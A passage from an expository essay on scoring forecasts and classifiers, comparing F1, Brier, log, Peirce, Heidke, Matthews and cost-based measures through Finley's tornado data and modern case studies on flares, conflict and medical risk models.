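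The penalty is also larger than it needs to be. With three categories, the best possible Brier score with the wrong category on top is about 0.5, for a near-tie between the right category and a wrong one. The worst with the right category on top is about 0.667. Ahmadian shows that any penalty above the difference, 0.167, is enough, which is a quarter of the original one. Larger penalties bring the score closer to a simple count of errors. He reports that the released code used an effective penalty of 2 for three categories, so it ranked models mainly by how many errors they made. (The pseudocode in the 2024 paper uses a smaller penalty that matches the published formula.)

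Ahmadian and colleagues tested their scores on nine datasets by using them to choose which version of a neural network to keep during training. Choosing by the penalised Brier score instead of the ordinary one raised macro F1 on every dataset, by 0.03 to 7.1 percentage points. It isn't clear that the "superior" property was responsible. In Ahmadian's later experiments with ten categories, average macro F1 kept rising as the penalty grew well beyond the minimum, although the trend could have been noise. The pattern did not appear with 47 categories. A heavier penalty may help simply because it makes the score depend more on labels, and macro F1 is calculated from labels.

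More basically, all the probabilities in a forecast matter, not just which category is on top. The forecaster who reported 51/49/0 gave the actual outcome a probability of 49% and correctly ruled out a crisis. The one who reported 33/34/33 knew almost nothing and had the right category on top by only one percentage point. The 51/49/0 forecast would have been more useful to anyone deciding whether to prepare for a crisis.

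Penalties of this kind don't help with rare categories either. In the running example, forecasters who always give "stable" the highest probability all get the same penalty on the same 200 cases, even if one of them can tell a 30% risk of crisis from a 1% risk and the others can't. The penalty makes sense if users will act only on the most probable category and consider all errors equally bad, but then they could just count the errors.

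### Should a zero probability be unforgivable?

The log score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast that assigned zero probability to the outcome that occurred. Dimitriadis and colleagues call this a value judgement and note that the economist Reinhard Selten considered it "unacceptable". This penalty alone can decide a comparison. In their solar flare data, the Korean forecast beat the Dublin one on the Brier score but ranked last on the log score because its score was infinite.

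The argument for the log score is that it gives weight to users for whom a miss would be catastrophic. As Flores and colleagues explain in their *Consequentialist Critique*, it gives equal weight to equal steps in the logarithm of the ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm. Users who consider a miss 1,000 to 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm therefore count about as much as those who consider it 10 to 100 times as bad. When a crisis occurs, each tenfold cut in its reported probability adds 2.3 to the log score's penalty, because another group of users would have failed to prepare. The penalty for a report of zero is infinite, because it would leave every such group unprepared and the number of groups is unlimited.

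The Brier score changes little when a forecaster reports zero instead of a small probability. If a crisis occurs, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance gets a two-category Brier score of 1.96, and one who called it impossible gets 2. Reporting zero when the true risk is one in 1,000 worsens the expected score by only 0.000002. The Brier score is therefore a poor test of forecasts used to insure against floods or monitor a reactor, where the difference between one in 1,000 and impossible may be the most important part of the forecast.

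A forecast probability of zero, however, is sometimes only a rounding error or the output of a model trained on data with no crises. If a crisis then occurs, the log score is infinite, and the forecaster cannot be compared with anyone else who made the same mistake. Much of the difficulty comes from exact zeros. In a set of 1,000 cases, giving one crisis a probability of 0.01% instead of 1% raises the average log score by only 0.005.

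A floor on the probabilities is therefore a reasonable compromise. With Metaculus's limits of 0.1% and 99.9%, the largest possible loss on a yes-or-no question is 6.9. If the evaluator moves more extreme forecasts to the nearest limit, the score remains proper but not strictly proper, because all forecasts beyond the same limit get the same score. A floor of one in a million would double the largest loss to 13.8. The evaluator should choose the floor before seeing the forecasts, and set it low enough to preserve any differences in risk that users care about.

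## Which score should be used when only labels are available?

In 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. For three months he had forecast, usually twice a day, whether there would be a tornado in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, gives the counts:

| True outcome | Forecast tornado | Forecast no tornado | Total |
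|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 28 | 23 | 51 |
| No tornado | 72 | 2,680 | 2,752 |
| Total | 100 | 2,703 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. Finley had stated no probabilities, so his critics could score only his labels, and people still use the scores they devised.

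Gilbert proposed two scores. The first divides the hits by all the cases in which a tornado was forecast or observed, TP / (TP + FP + FN), which gives 28/123, or 0.228. The second subtracts the hits expected by chance from both the top and the bottom of that fraction. Someone who issued Finley's 100 warnings at random would have hit 100 × 51 / 2,803, or about 1.8, of the tornadoes, so the second score is (28 − 1.8) / (123 − 1.8), or 0.216.

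The philosopher C. S. Peirce took another approach. He imagined that an infallible forecaster had made some of the forecasts and that someone guessing at random had made the rest. The infallible forecaster's share is the score, and it works out as

Se + Sp − 1.

Finley's sensitivity was 0.549 and his specificity was 0.974, so his Peirce score was 0.523.

### The threat score is F1 in another form

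Weather forecasters now call Gilbert's first score the "threat score" or "critical success index". Murphy traces these names to researchers who reinvented it in 1949 and 1975. As Hand and colleagues note, it is the same as F*, the measure related to F1 that was described earlier. To see the relation, let e be the number of errors, FP + FN. Then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + e) and 2 − F1 = 2(TP + e) / (2TP + e),

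and dividing the first by the second gives

F1 / (2 − F1) = TP / (TP + e).

The threat score equals F1/(2 − F1), so it rises whenever F1 rises. Finley's F1 was 56/151, or 0.371, which gives a threat score of 0.371/1.629, or 0.228. Forecasts of a single category therefore always rank in the same order under both scores, but models can rank differently when each score is averaged over several categories.

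The threat score therefore has the same faults as F1. Gilbert himself complained about one of them, that his ratio depended on whether the event was common or rare. It was 0.228 for "tornado" but 0.966 for "no tornado". The score also gives no credit for near misses. Hazen's *Verification of Tornado Predictions* (1887) applied it to the forecasts for June 1885, which had 8 hits, 32 false alarms and 13 misses, and got 15%. Hazen objected that a tornado just outside the district counted the same as one that was hundreds of miles away.

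### Expected cost

The most direct way to grade labels is to say how bad each kind of error is and add up the damage. Let cᵢⱼ be the cost of forecasting category j when category i occurs, let Pᵢ be the prevalence of category i, and let Rᵢⱼ be the share of its cases that the model forecast as j. Then

expected cost = Σ cᵢⱼPᵢRᵢⱼ,

where the sum covers every pair of categories. Ferrer divides this by the expected cost of the cheapest constant forecast. A normalised cost of 0 is perfect, and anything above 1 is worse than ignoring the model and making the same forecast every time.

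Here are the results for Models A and B on the crisis question, if a false alarm costs 1:

| Cost of a missed crisis | Total cost, A | Total cost, B | Cheapest constant forecast | Normalised cost, A | Normalised cost, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 80 | 50 (never warn) | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 310 | 170 | 500 (never warn) | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| 50 | 1,510 | 570 | 950 (always warn) | 1.59 | 0.60 |

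The models still tie at a cost ratio of three, but the normalised cost also shows when a model is worse than making the same forecast every time, which the ranking alone would not show. Model B is worse than never declaring a crisis if a miss is no worse than a false alarm, and Model A is worse than always declaring one if a miss is 50 times as bad.

The same calculation answers Gilbert's criticism better than a single score does. Finley's forecasts beat never forecasting a tornado if a miss is more than 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm, and they beat always forecasting one if a miss is less than about 117 times as bad. They were therefore useful to most people who feared tornadoes, even though never forecasting one would have been more accurate.

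Expected cost changes with prevalence, but Ferrer points out that the evaluator can set Pᵢ to the prevalence users expect to face instead of taking it from the test data. With their error rates unchanged, Models A and B would tie at a cost ratio of 1.4 instead of 3 if crises made up 10% of cases, and at about 16 if they made up 1%.

Correct forecasts can also have costs. Hand and colleagues describe a measure for card fraud in which every alarm incurs the cost of an investigation, whether or not it finds fraud. If every crisis warning from Models A and B has a cost of 1, including the correct ones, the models tie at a cost ratio of 4 instead of 3.

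The main weakness of expected cost is that someone has to choose the costs. People who use the same forecast may disagree about them, and an evaluator who already prefers one model can pick a cost ratio that favours it. To compare two models on one category, users need only decide whether their cost ratio is above or below the break-even ratio. Choosing costs is much harder when there are many categories and many kinds of user.

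A high expected cost also doesn't mean that a model's probabilities are poor, because someone may have set its threshold for a different user.

### Net benefit

Medical researchers often use a version of expected cost called net benefit:

net benefit = TP/N − [p/(1 − p)] × FP/N,

where p is the probability at which the user would just be willing to act. Someone who considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm has a p of 1/11, so each false alarm cancels a tenth of a hit. Model A's net benefit for crises is then (20 − 1)/1,000, or 0.019, and Model B's is (40 − 7)/1,000, or 0.033. In other words, Model B is worth 33 hits per 1,000 cases after paying for its false alarms.

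Ferrer shows that net benefit equals the prevalence minus the expected cost if a miss costs 1 and a false alarm costs p/(1 − p), so the two measures rank models in the same order on the same cases. Ferrer prefers normalised cost because its reference point is fixed. The highest possible net benefit is the prevalence, which falls as the category gets rarer, and a positive net benefit is not always good. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, Model A's net benefit is 0.020, but warning of a crisis every time would give 0.031.

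The idea is almost as old as Finley's table. Peirce's 1884 paper gave a formula for the average profit per forecast, which Murphy thinks may be the first mathematical treatment of the value of weather forecasts.

### Macro recall and the Peirce score

With two categories, macro recall is the average of sensitivity and specificity. It therefore equals (Peirce score + 1)/2 and ranks models in the same order as the Peirce score, which medical researchers call "Youden's J". If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, a change in prevalence doesn't affect either measure.

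Opitz gives a helpful interpretation of macro recall for any number of categories. Suppose that a forecaster bets one coin on each forecast, at fair odds based on how common each outcome is. A correct bet on "crisis" then pays 20 coins and a correct bet on "stable" pays 1.25. Over N cases and n categories, the net winnings are

N × (n × macro recall − 1).

Model A would win 875 coins on the 1,000 cases and Model B would win 1,367. Someone who guessed at random would expect to break even.

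Fair odds are also the source of the Peirce score's main weakness. The payout for a rare outcome is so large that betting on it repeatedly can be worthwhile. In Finley's data, one more hit offsets about 54 more false alarms (2,752/51). If he had caught all 51 tornadoes but also raised 1,300 false alarms, his Peirce score would have risen slightly, from 0.523 to 0.528, although 96% of his warnings would have been wrong. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, explains that correct "no" forecasts dominate the table when an event is rare, so the Peirce score is close to sensitivity.

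The Peirce score implies a cost ratio of 19 for crises in the running example. At that ratio, each model's normalised cost equals 1 minus its Peirce score, which gives 0.61 for Model A and 0.27 for Model B.

Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, argue that the Peirce score is nevertheless the right one for avalanches, tornadoes and similar dangers. They set three conditions and find that no other score in the forecasting literature meets them all:

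- The score should correct for successes that come by chance.
- It should measure how well the forecasts fit the events, not how well the events fit the forecasts.
- It should penalise misses more than false alarms.

The second condition is the most contentious, because it excludes precision and every score that contains it. The argument for it is that forecasters try to match the weather and can't improve a forecast by changing the weather. Peirce's score is based on an imagined forecaster who knows everything. In 1885 M. H. Doolittle, another of Finley's critics, joked that a score that starts from the forecasts would instead need a djinn who makes the weather match them.

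This explains well what forecasters are trying to do, but it doesn't establish what their users need to know. Someone deciding whether to close a mountain road after a warning has good reason to ask how often such warnings come true.

Ebert and Milne illustrate the third condition with two sets of forecasts that are both 98.8% accurate. The first set, with one miss and five false alarms, has a Peirce score of 0.823. The second, with five misses and one false alarm, has a score of 0.498. But the Peirce score penalises misses more heavily than false alarms here because the event is rare, not because it is severe. If an event were both common and severe, the score would penalise false alarms more, as Ebert and Milne acknowledge.

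Ebert and Milne also show that the choice of score affects when warnings are issued, using results that Heierli and colleagues published in 2004 for a method that compares each day with the most similar days on record. The method forecasts an avalanche if at least k of those days had one. The Peirce score is highest when k is 2 for Swiss data and 3 for Scottish data, while the Heidke score (described below) is highest at 3 and 5. Choosing k by the Peirce score therefore leads to more warnings, even though at least 70% of the Swiss warnings were wrong at every value of k. Ebert and Milne regard this as a strength of the Peirce score when lives are at stake. That judgement depends on how they weigh missed avalanches against false alarms, and it would be easier to examine if they stated the weights.

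### Cohen's kappa and the Heidke score

Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two raters, and the Heidke score, which weather forecasters use, have the same formula:

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

Here "chance" is the expected accuracy of someone who names categories at random, each as often as the forecaster did. If bᵢ is the share of forecasts that name category i, chance is Σπᵢbᵢ. The formula works for any number of categories.

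Finley made 95 errors. Issuing 100 tornado warnings at random would have produced about 147 errors on average, so Finley made 36% fewer, which gives a Heidke score of 0.36. Doolittle worked out this score in 1888, almost 40 years before Heidke, but said he did not claim it had "any scientific value".

His doubts were reasonable, because the Heidke score compares each forecaster with a different random guesser. Someone who never forecast a tornado would have made only 51 errors but would score zero, because the matching random guesser would also issue no warnings and make 51 errors. The score therefore ranks Finley, who made 95 errors, above this forecaster. That ranking makes sense as a correction for chance, since the second forecaster showed no skill, but it means that a higher Heidke score does not imply fewer errors or smaller losses for any particular user.

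Opitz proves that an additional error can sometimes raise kappa. If a forecaster has ten misses, ten false alarms and no correct forecasts, kappa is −1, and ten more false alarms raise it to −0.8. With two categories, this can happen only when kappa is negative, so it rarely matters for a forecast anyone would consider using.

### The Matthews correlation

The Matthews correlation coefficient is the ordinary correlation between forecasts and outcomes when both are coded as 0 or 1:

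(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

The Matthews correlation coefficient ranges from −1 to 1, and random guessing gives about 0. For Finley's tornado forecasts, it is 0.377. Doolittle proposed the square of this coefficient as a score in 1885, and for Finley's forecasts that score is 0.142.

Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend MCC over accuracy and F1 for two-category problems in every scientific field. Unlike F1, MCC takes account of true negatives and does not change when the positive and negative categories are swapped. They also say MCC is the only measure that is high only when a model gets most positives and most negatives right. That claim is too strong, because a Peirce score of 0.9 also requires both sensitivity and specificity to be at least 0.9.

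Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, make a better argument. A high Matthews correlation also requires most of the positive forecasts and most of the negative forecasts to be correct. Their comparison with the Peirce score uses the formula

Matthews correlation = √{π(1 − π) / [b(1 − b)]} × (Se + Sp − 1),

where b is the share of cases that the model forecast as positive. Consider a model with a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.95. Its Peirce score is 0.94 at any prevalence. If only 1% of cases are positive, five out of six of its alarms are false, and its Matthews correlation is 0.40.

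Ferrer objects to the factor under the square root. For a given Peirce score, the Matthews correlation is higher when the forecasts are more lopsided, whether or not the outcomes are. In one of her examples, there are 500 positive and 500 negative cases, and every system makes 250 errors. The Matthews correlation is 0.50 for a system with 125 misses and 125 false alarms, but 0.58 for a system whose errors are all misses or all false alarms. It is hard to think of a user who would prefer both of these extremes to an even split.

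The factor also makes the Matthews correlation depend on prevalence. The following table keeps Finley's sensitivity and specificity and changes only how common tornadoes are:

| Score | 1.8% (actual) | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Threat score | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Heidke score, or kappa | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Peirce score | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

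Correcting for chance therefore does not remove the effect of prevalence. The Heidke score rises and then falls as prevalence increases. Chicco and colleagues concede that the effect of prevalence can make the Matthews correlation meaningless, and that it may be best to ignore the measure if the prevalence in a study doesn't reflect the population of interest. In many medical studies, the prevalence depends on how many healthy people the researchers happened to recruit for comparison.

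### Several categories, in order or not

Finley's critics did not settle whether one number could grade forecasts of three or more outcomes. Peirce said he had a solution but did not publish it, and Doolittle thought there wasn't one. More than a century later, Murphy concluded that every proposal involved simplifying assumptions, restrictive conditions or arbitrary weights.

In 1992, Gandin and Murphy proposed giving each combination of outcome and forecast a fixed number of points and averaging the points over all cases. They required that a perfect set of forecasts score 1, that any constant forecast score 0, and that the points stay the same if the outcome and the forecast swap places. With two categories, only the Peirce score satisfies these conditions. With three categories, the conditions leave two of the point values free.

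Gerrity proposed a convenient way to fill the gap when the categories have a natural order. Cut the scale at each possible place, calculate the Peirce score for the two sides of each cut, and average the results. If the order is crisis, stable, improvement, the first cut separates crises from everything else and the second separates improvements from everything else. With the prevalences in the running example, the points are:

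| True outcome | Forecast crisis | Forecast stable | Forecast improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 9.59 | −0.41 | −1.00 |
| Stable | −0.41 | 0.11 | −0.47 |
| Improvement | −1.00 | −0.47 | 2.86 |

Under the Gerrity score, forecasting an improvement when a crisis occurs loses more points than forecasting stability, as it should. Model A scores 0.43 and Model B scores 0.69.

The table also shows the score's main weakness, which is that it encourages over-forecasting of crises. A correct crisis forecast earns about 84 times as many points as a correct stable one. Correctly forecasting a crisis that the model had called stable gains 10 points, while wrongly calling a stable case a crisis loses about 0.53, so one more hit is worth 19 such false alarms. The Peirce score has the same exchange rate and the same weakness. The Gerrity score also varies more with prevalence than the two-category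 Peirce score does, because each side of a cut may combine several categories whose proportions can shift.

The Gerrity score is unsuitable if the categories have no natural order. Macro recall, kappa and a cost matrix all work for unordered categories, and a cost matrix also works for ordered ones. A cost matrix can also give a missed crisis and a false alarm different penalties, which the Gandin–Murphy points cannot do because they are symmetric.

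### Why the recommendations conflict

Much of the disagreement is about whether researchers need a standard score at all. Chicco and Jurman want one that everybody can use. In *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (2023), they argue that the Matthews correlation should also replace the ROC AUC, a popular measure that averages a model's performance over all thresholds. A common standard makes papers easier to compare and stops authors from choosing whichever score makes their model look best. However, the Matthews correlation does not correspond to any user's losses, and it depends on prevalence, which limits comparisons between datasets.

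Ferrer would instead use expected cost for most if not all tasks that require labels. As with macro F1, expected cost seems the better choice when the forecasts serve a known purpose, even if the evaluator can give only a range of cost ratios. This is less clear for a public benchmark.

Opitz wants evaluators to justify each score they use, and he would accept several "winners" if no single score has a strong justification. About 74% of the overview papers he examined gave no argument for their metric or only a stock phrase such as "as is standard". If the accepted scores disagree, his advice gives readers no way to choose between them, but a cost ratio would.

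### When F1 is defensible

F1 is easiest to defend when one category is of interest and nobody can sensibly count the rest. Ebert and Milne, who reject it for avalanches, quote the statistician Ian Jolliffe's view that it is useful when the number of true negatives is unknown, hard to define or so large that it dominates most other measures. The earlier examples, document search and finding names in text, can fit this description.

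In such cases, F1's lack of a correction for chance hardly matters either. As the number of true negatives grows, the expected hits from random guessing shrink towards zero, and the Heidke score approaches F1. Finley's table is close to this limit, with a Heidke score of 0.355 and an F1 of 0.371. The Peirce score is less helpful, because specificity is close to 1 for every system and only sensitivity separates them. A search engine could return hundreds of irrelevant documents without much effect on its Peirce score.

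Even then, F1 is not the only usable score, because a total that counts each miss as c and each false alarm as 1 does not require the number of true negatives either. Someone who knows that missing a relevant document is about five times as bad as reading an irrelevant one can compare two search engines on 5FN + FP. F1 is therefore most defensible when the negatives are uncountable and nobody can say how the two errors compare, as when a search engine serves thousands of people with different needs. The systems should also be tested on the same queries and documents.

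## Does the choice of score change which model wins?

The choice of score often changes which model wins. In the running example, Model A has the higher accuracy and Model B has the higher macro recall. Studies of real classifiers and forecasters report similar reversals, although some of the gaps between competitors are small enough to be due to chance.

### A contest to classify tweets

In 2017, SemEval, an annual series of contests in language processing, asked teams to classify tweets as positive, negative or neutral. The organisers ranked 37 systems by macro recall, and Opitz later rescored them with other measures. Here are four of the top eight:

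| System | Official rank | Macro recall | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Recall in each category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.681 | 0.651 | 0.654 | 0.83, 0.51, 0.70 |
| B | 1 | 0.681 | 0.658 | 0.660 | 0.88, 0.51, 0.65 |
| C | 3 | 0.676 | 0.661 | 0.660 | 0.82, 0.56, 0.65 |
| E | 5 | 0.669 | 0.664 | 0.660 | 0.70, 0.64, 0.67 |

Systems A and B shared first place, but System E had the highest accuracy of the eight systems. Ranked by macro F1, System A would have come fourth, behind three systems tied for first.

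Opitz suggests that we may prefer System E if we don't know how common each kind of tweet will be, but that depends on how cautious we are. If every mix of tweets is equally plausible, expected accuracy equals macro recall, so System B is slightly better on average. But System B's accuracy could fall towards 0.51 if most tweets belonged to its worst category, while System E's could not fall below 0.64. Similar recalls across categories are not enough on their own, since System H, which came eighth, had the most even recalls but a lower recall than System E in every category.

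Official rankings may affect which work gets noticed. Opitz found 555 citations for the paper on System A, 271 for System B and no more than 30 for any of the other six, though he calls this a very coarse measure of popularity. Contest organisers seldom justify the score that produces the ranking. Of the 42 overview papers in his survey, only about five gave a sensible argument for their metric. (He prints this share as 10.9%, but five out of 42 is 11.9%.)

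### Solar flares

*Verification of the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center solar flare forecast (1998-2024)* (Camporeale and Berger, 2025) compares the official US flare forecasts with several simple baselines over 9,828 days. For each day, the official forecasts give the probabilities of at least one M-class flare and of at least one X-class flare, which is ten times as strong. M-class flares occurred on 20.6% of days and X-class flares on 2.6%.

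The persistence baseline predicts that tomorrow will be like today. Climatology, logistic regression and naive Bayes each estimate a probability from the sunspot number and the number of days since the last flare. The fifth baseline averages the other four. The table shows results for M-class flares one day ahead, first with a warning threshold of 50% and then with the threshold that gave each forecast its highest Peirce score. The Brier scores are half the size of two-category scores, as in the earlier flare comparison.

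| Forecast | F1, 50% threshold | F1, tuned | Peirce, 50% threshold | Peirce, tuned | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| Average of baselines | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Persistence | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Logistic regression | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Climatology | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

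At the 50% threshold, the average of the baselines has the highest F1, naive Bayes has the highest Peirce score and the official forecast has the best Brier score. Tuning the thresholds moves the official forecast from fourth to first on the Peirce score. It also raises logistic regression's F1 from 0.24 to 0.56, although the model's probabilities and Brier score stay the same. The F1-scores at the 50% threshold therefore depended heavily on the choice of threshold.

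The conflict between the two scores is greater for X-class flares. At the 50% threshold, persistence has an F1 of 0.21 against 0.13 for the official forecast, but its Brier score is twice as bad (0.04 against 0.02).

Camporeale and Berger conclude that the official forecasts do not outperform the baselines. They discount the Brier score because rare events make it look good for everyone. A low score alone is therefore weak evidence of skill, but the rarity of events doesn't explain why forecasters facing the same days score differently. Reporting the 20.6% base rate every day would have given a Brier score of 0.163 for M-class flares. The official forecast improves on this by about a third, while persistence does worse. For X-class flares, the base-rate score is 0.025, which is too close to the official forecast's rounded score of 0.02 to tell how much skill that forecast had.

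They also seem to be mistaken in interpreting the low tuned thresholds, 20% for M-class flares and 5% for X-class, as a sign of poor calibration. They argue that a calibrated forecast should have a threshold near 50%. But under the Peirce score, a miss counts (1 − π)/π times as much as a false alarm, where π is the prevalence, so a calibrated forecaster gets the best score by issuing a warning whenever the risk is above π. The tuned thresholds are close to the prevalences of 20.6% and 2.6%, especially since the official X-class forecasts never take a value between 2% and 5%. Better evidence of miscalibration is that X-class probabilities above 20% tended to be too high.

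A newer flare model also looks better when judged on its probabilities than on its labels. *SHAPE* (2026) reports a Peirce score of 0.351 for flares of M-class or above, against 0.353 for persistence, so the labels alone give no reason to use the model. On the Brier score, the model was 16% better than climatology, with a 95% interval from 14% to 19%. The comparison is incomplete, though, because the baseline is persistence for the Peirce score and climatology for the Brier score.

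### Armed conflict

*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) forecasts a probability distribution for the level of conflict in each map cell and month. The table shows its results for 2018, and lower is better on every score. The two proper scores in the middle columns evaluate the full distribution, while the two error measures on the right evaluate only the most probable value.

| Forecast | Continuous ranked probability score | Log score | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
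|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global model | 0.130 | 0.068 | 62.4 | 0.149 |
| Local model | 0.138 | 0.082 | 59.7 | 0.152 |
| Combined model | 0.132 | 0.069 | 61.7 | 0.154 |
| Always zero | 0.144 | 0.092 | 65.8 | 0.144 |

The global model wins on both proper scores, and the local model wins on squared error. A forecast of no conflict anywhere wins on absolute error, because the median minimises expected absolute error and is zero wherever peace is more likely than not. Absolute error is a reasonable score for someone who wants to know the median, but it is a poor way to choose an early-warning system.

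Accuracy causes the same problem in studies that forecast categories. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) asked language models to label conflict trends as escalating, de-escalating, stable or peaceful. One set of results has an accuracy of 0.746, a macro recall of exactly 0.25 and a macro F1 of 0.214, which are the scores a forecaster would get by naming the largest category every time. In the corresponding results from a second experiment, accuracy fell to 0.729 but macro F1 rose to 0.333. The figures are consistent with a test of 59 forecasts, which would mean that the second experiment had one fewer correct answer. The first set of labels ranks higher on accuracy, even though it did not distinguish one case from another.

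Small categories are sometimes easy to predict, and then the usual argument for macro averaging, that it protects small, difficult categories, doesn't apply. *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025), which also forecasts four conflict trends, rejects macro averages because its smallest categories, "zero" and "plateau", were easy to predict and would have made the models look better than they were.

### Better probabilities with a lower F1

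Improving a model's probabilities can lower its F1. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, examine a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They tested it on 894 women, 434 of whom had malignant tumours. The model's probabilities were too low on average, so they recalibrated it. This kept the women in the same order of risk. The labels below use a threshold of 10% for advanced surgery, both before and after recalibration:

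| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Sensitivity | 0.954 | 0.984 |
| Specificity | 0.643 | 0.415 |
| Accuracy | 0.794 | 0.691 |
| F1 | 0.818 | 0.756 |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 |

Recalibration raised many women's probabilities above 10%. The sensitivities and specificities imply 13 more hits and 105 more false alarms, or about eight false alarms per hit. At a 10% threshold, net benefit counts one hit as equal to nine false alarms, so it rises slightly. But at an F1 of 0.818, one more hit offsets only 1.4 false alarms, so F1 falls sharply.

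If the researchers had chosen each version's threshold to maximize F1, both versions would have reached the same score, because they rank the women identically. The reversal happens because doctors chose the threshold for medical reasons, as they should, and F1 weighs false positives against missed cases differently than that threshold does.

### What guidance recommends and what evaluators use

Van Calster and colleagues judge 32 measures by two criteria: whether the measure is proper, and whether it clearly measures either statistical performance or the value of decisions. A measure of the value of decisions must also give errors explicit weights. Seventeen measures meet both criteria, and F1 is the only one that meets neither.

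The published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), recommends that medical researchers always report four things:

- the ROC AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it;
- a calibration plot;
- a measure of clinical usefulness, such as net benefit over a range of thresholds;
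- a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the condition.

The Brier and log scores are not on the list. Van Calster and colleagues consider them acceptable but prefer to assess calibration and discrimination separately. They say overall scores are more convenient for comparing models.

Their statement that F1 is proper when the decision threshold equals the prevalence looks wrong. The threshold that maximises F1 is half of the best achievable F1, which usually differs from the prevalence. Correcting this would strengthen their case against F1. Their guidance covers yes-or-no outcomes in medicine, though they expect many of the principles to apply to other outcomes. They make no claim about tasks such as finding lesions in an image, where true negatives are not well defined.

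Other forecasting projects use different scores. Metaculus scores its forecasters with versions of the log score. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* used proper scores for its distributions, and its models ranked first at the map-cell level when VIEWS, a conflict-forecasting project, evaluated forecasts made before the outcomes were known. The language-model study of conflict trends graded labels with accuracy and several kinds of F1.

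### How uncertain is an F1-score?

An F1-score from a sample is only an estimate of how the model would do on other cases like these. Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores*, calculate how much a score would vary if the counts in the confusion matrix varied at random from sample to sample. For micro F1, the standard error is the usual one for a proportion, √[accuracy × (1 − accuracy)/N]. For a single category with e errors (misses plus false alarms), their approach gives a standard error of

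2√[TP × e × (TP + e)] / (2TP + e)².

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The intervals for the running example are:

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Micro F1 (accuracy) | 0.875 ± 0.020 | 0.795 ± 0.025 |
| Macro F1 | 0.681 ± 0.054 | 0.664 ± 0.041 |
| F1, stable | 0.931 ± 0.013 | 0.870 ± 0.018 |
| F1, improvement | 0.612 ± 0.072 | 0.623 ± 0.058 |
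| F1, crisis | 0.500 ± 0.134 | 0.500 ± 0.095 |

With 50 crises, Model A's crisis F1 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.37 to 0.63. Reducing the margin of error to 0.05 would take about 360 crises, or 7,200 cases with the same mix of outcomes. Model B's interval is narrower because it forecast more crises, so more cases affect its score. The tie at 0.50 is weak evidence that the models are equally good by this measure, because either could be ahead by about 0.16 if their errors are independent.

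The uncertainty about crises also affects macro F1, where the crisis category has a third of the weight. Model A leads by 0.017, but the margin of error on that lead is about 0.07 if the sampling errors in the two scores are independent. Testing both models on the same cases usually reduces the margin, because the same cases tend to be difficult for both. But those errors would need a correlation of about 0.97 for the lead to be statistically significant.

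The leads on accuracy and macro recall are much more secure. The confusion matrices don't show which cases both models got right, but they limit how much the two models' errors can differ. Even in the least favourable arrangement they allow, Model A's lead of 0.080 on accuracy is 4.4 standard errors and Model B's lead of 0.164 on macro recall is 3.7. The two scores therefore probably disagree because each model is better at what one of them measures, not because of chance.

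These formulas are approximations that work badly in small samples. Takahashi and colleagues simulated three categories with 80%, 10% and 10% of the cases. Their 95% intervals for macro F1 contained the true value only 86% of the time with 50 cases and 91% with 100, but 94% with 500 cases, about 50 of them in each small category. So 50 crises are enough for a reasonably trustworthy but wide interval.

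### Cases that are not independent

The intervals above assume that every case is independent, which is rarely true of forecasts. If a war causes crises in ten neighbouring districts, a model that misses one will probably miss the others. We then learn less about the model from those ten misses than from ten unrelated ones.

*Beyond Point Estimates* simulated data with 50 to 200 groups of 100 to 300 cases each. When all the cases in a group were strongly correlated, 95% intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true macro or micro F1 only 28% to 45% of the time. The remedy is to treat each group's total contribution to the confusion matrix as one observation and calculate the variance between groups. Intervals calculated this way contained the true value 91% to 95% of the time.

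The correction also changed a conclusion in real data. A model used phone sensor data from 25 people to identify six activities, such as walking and sitting. The researchers tested whether its macro F1 was above 0.755, and the estimate was 0.774. Treating every measurement as independent gave a standard error of 0.004 and a p-value below 0.001. Grouping the measurements by person raised the standard error to 0.020 and the p-value to 0.18, so the researchers could no longer conclude that the macro F1 was above 0.755.

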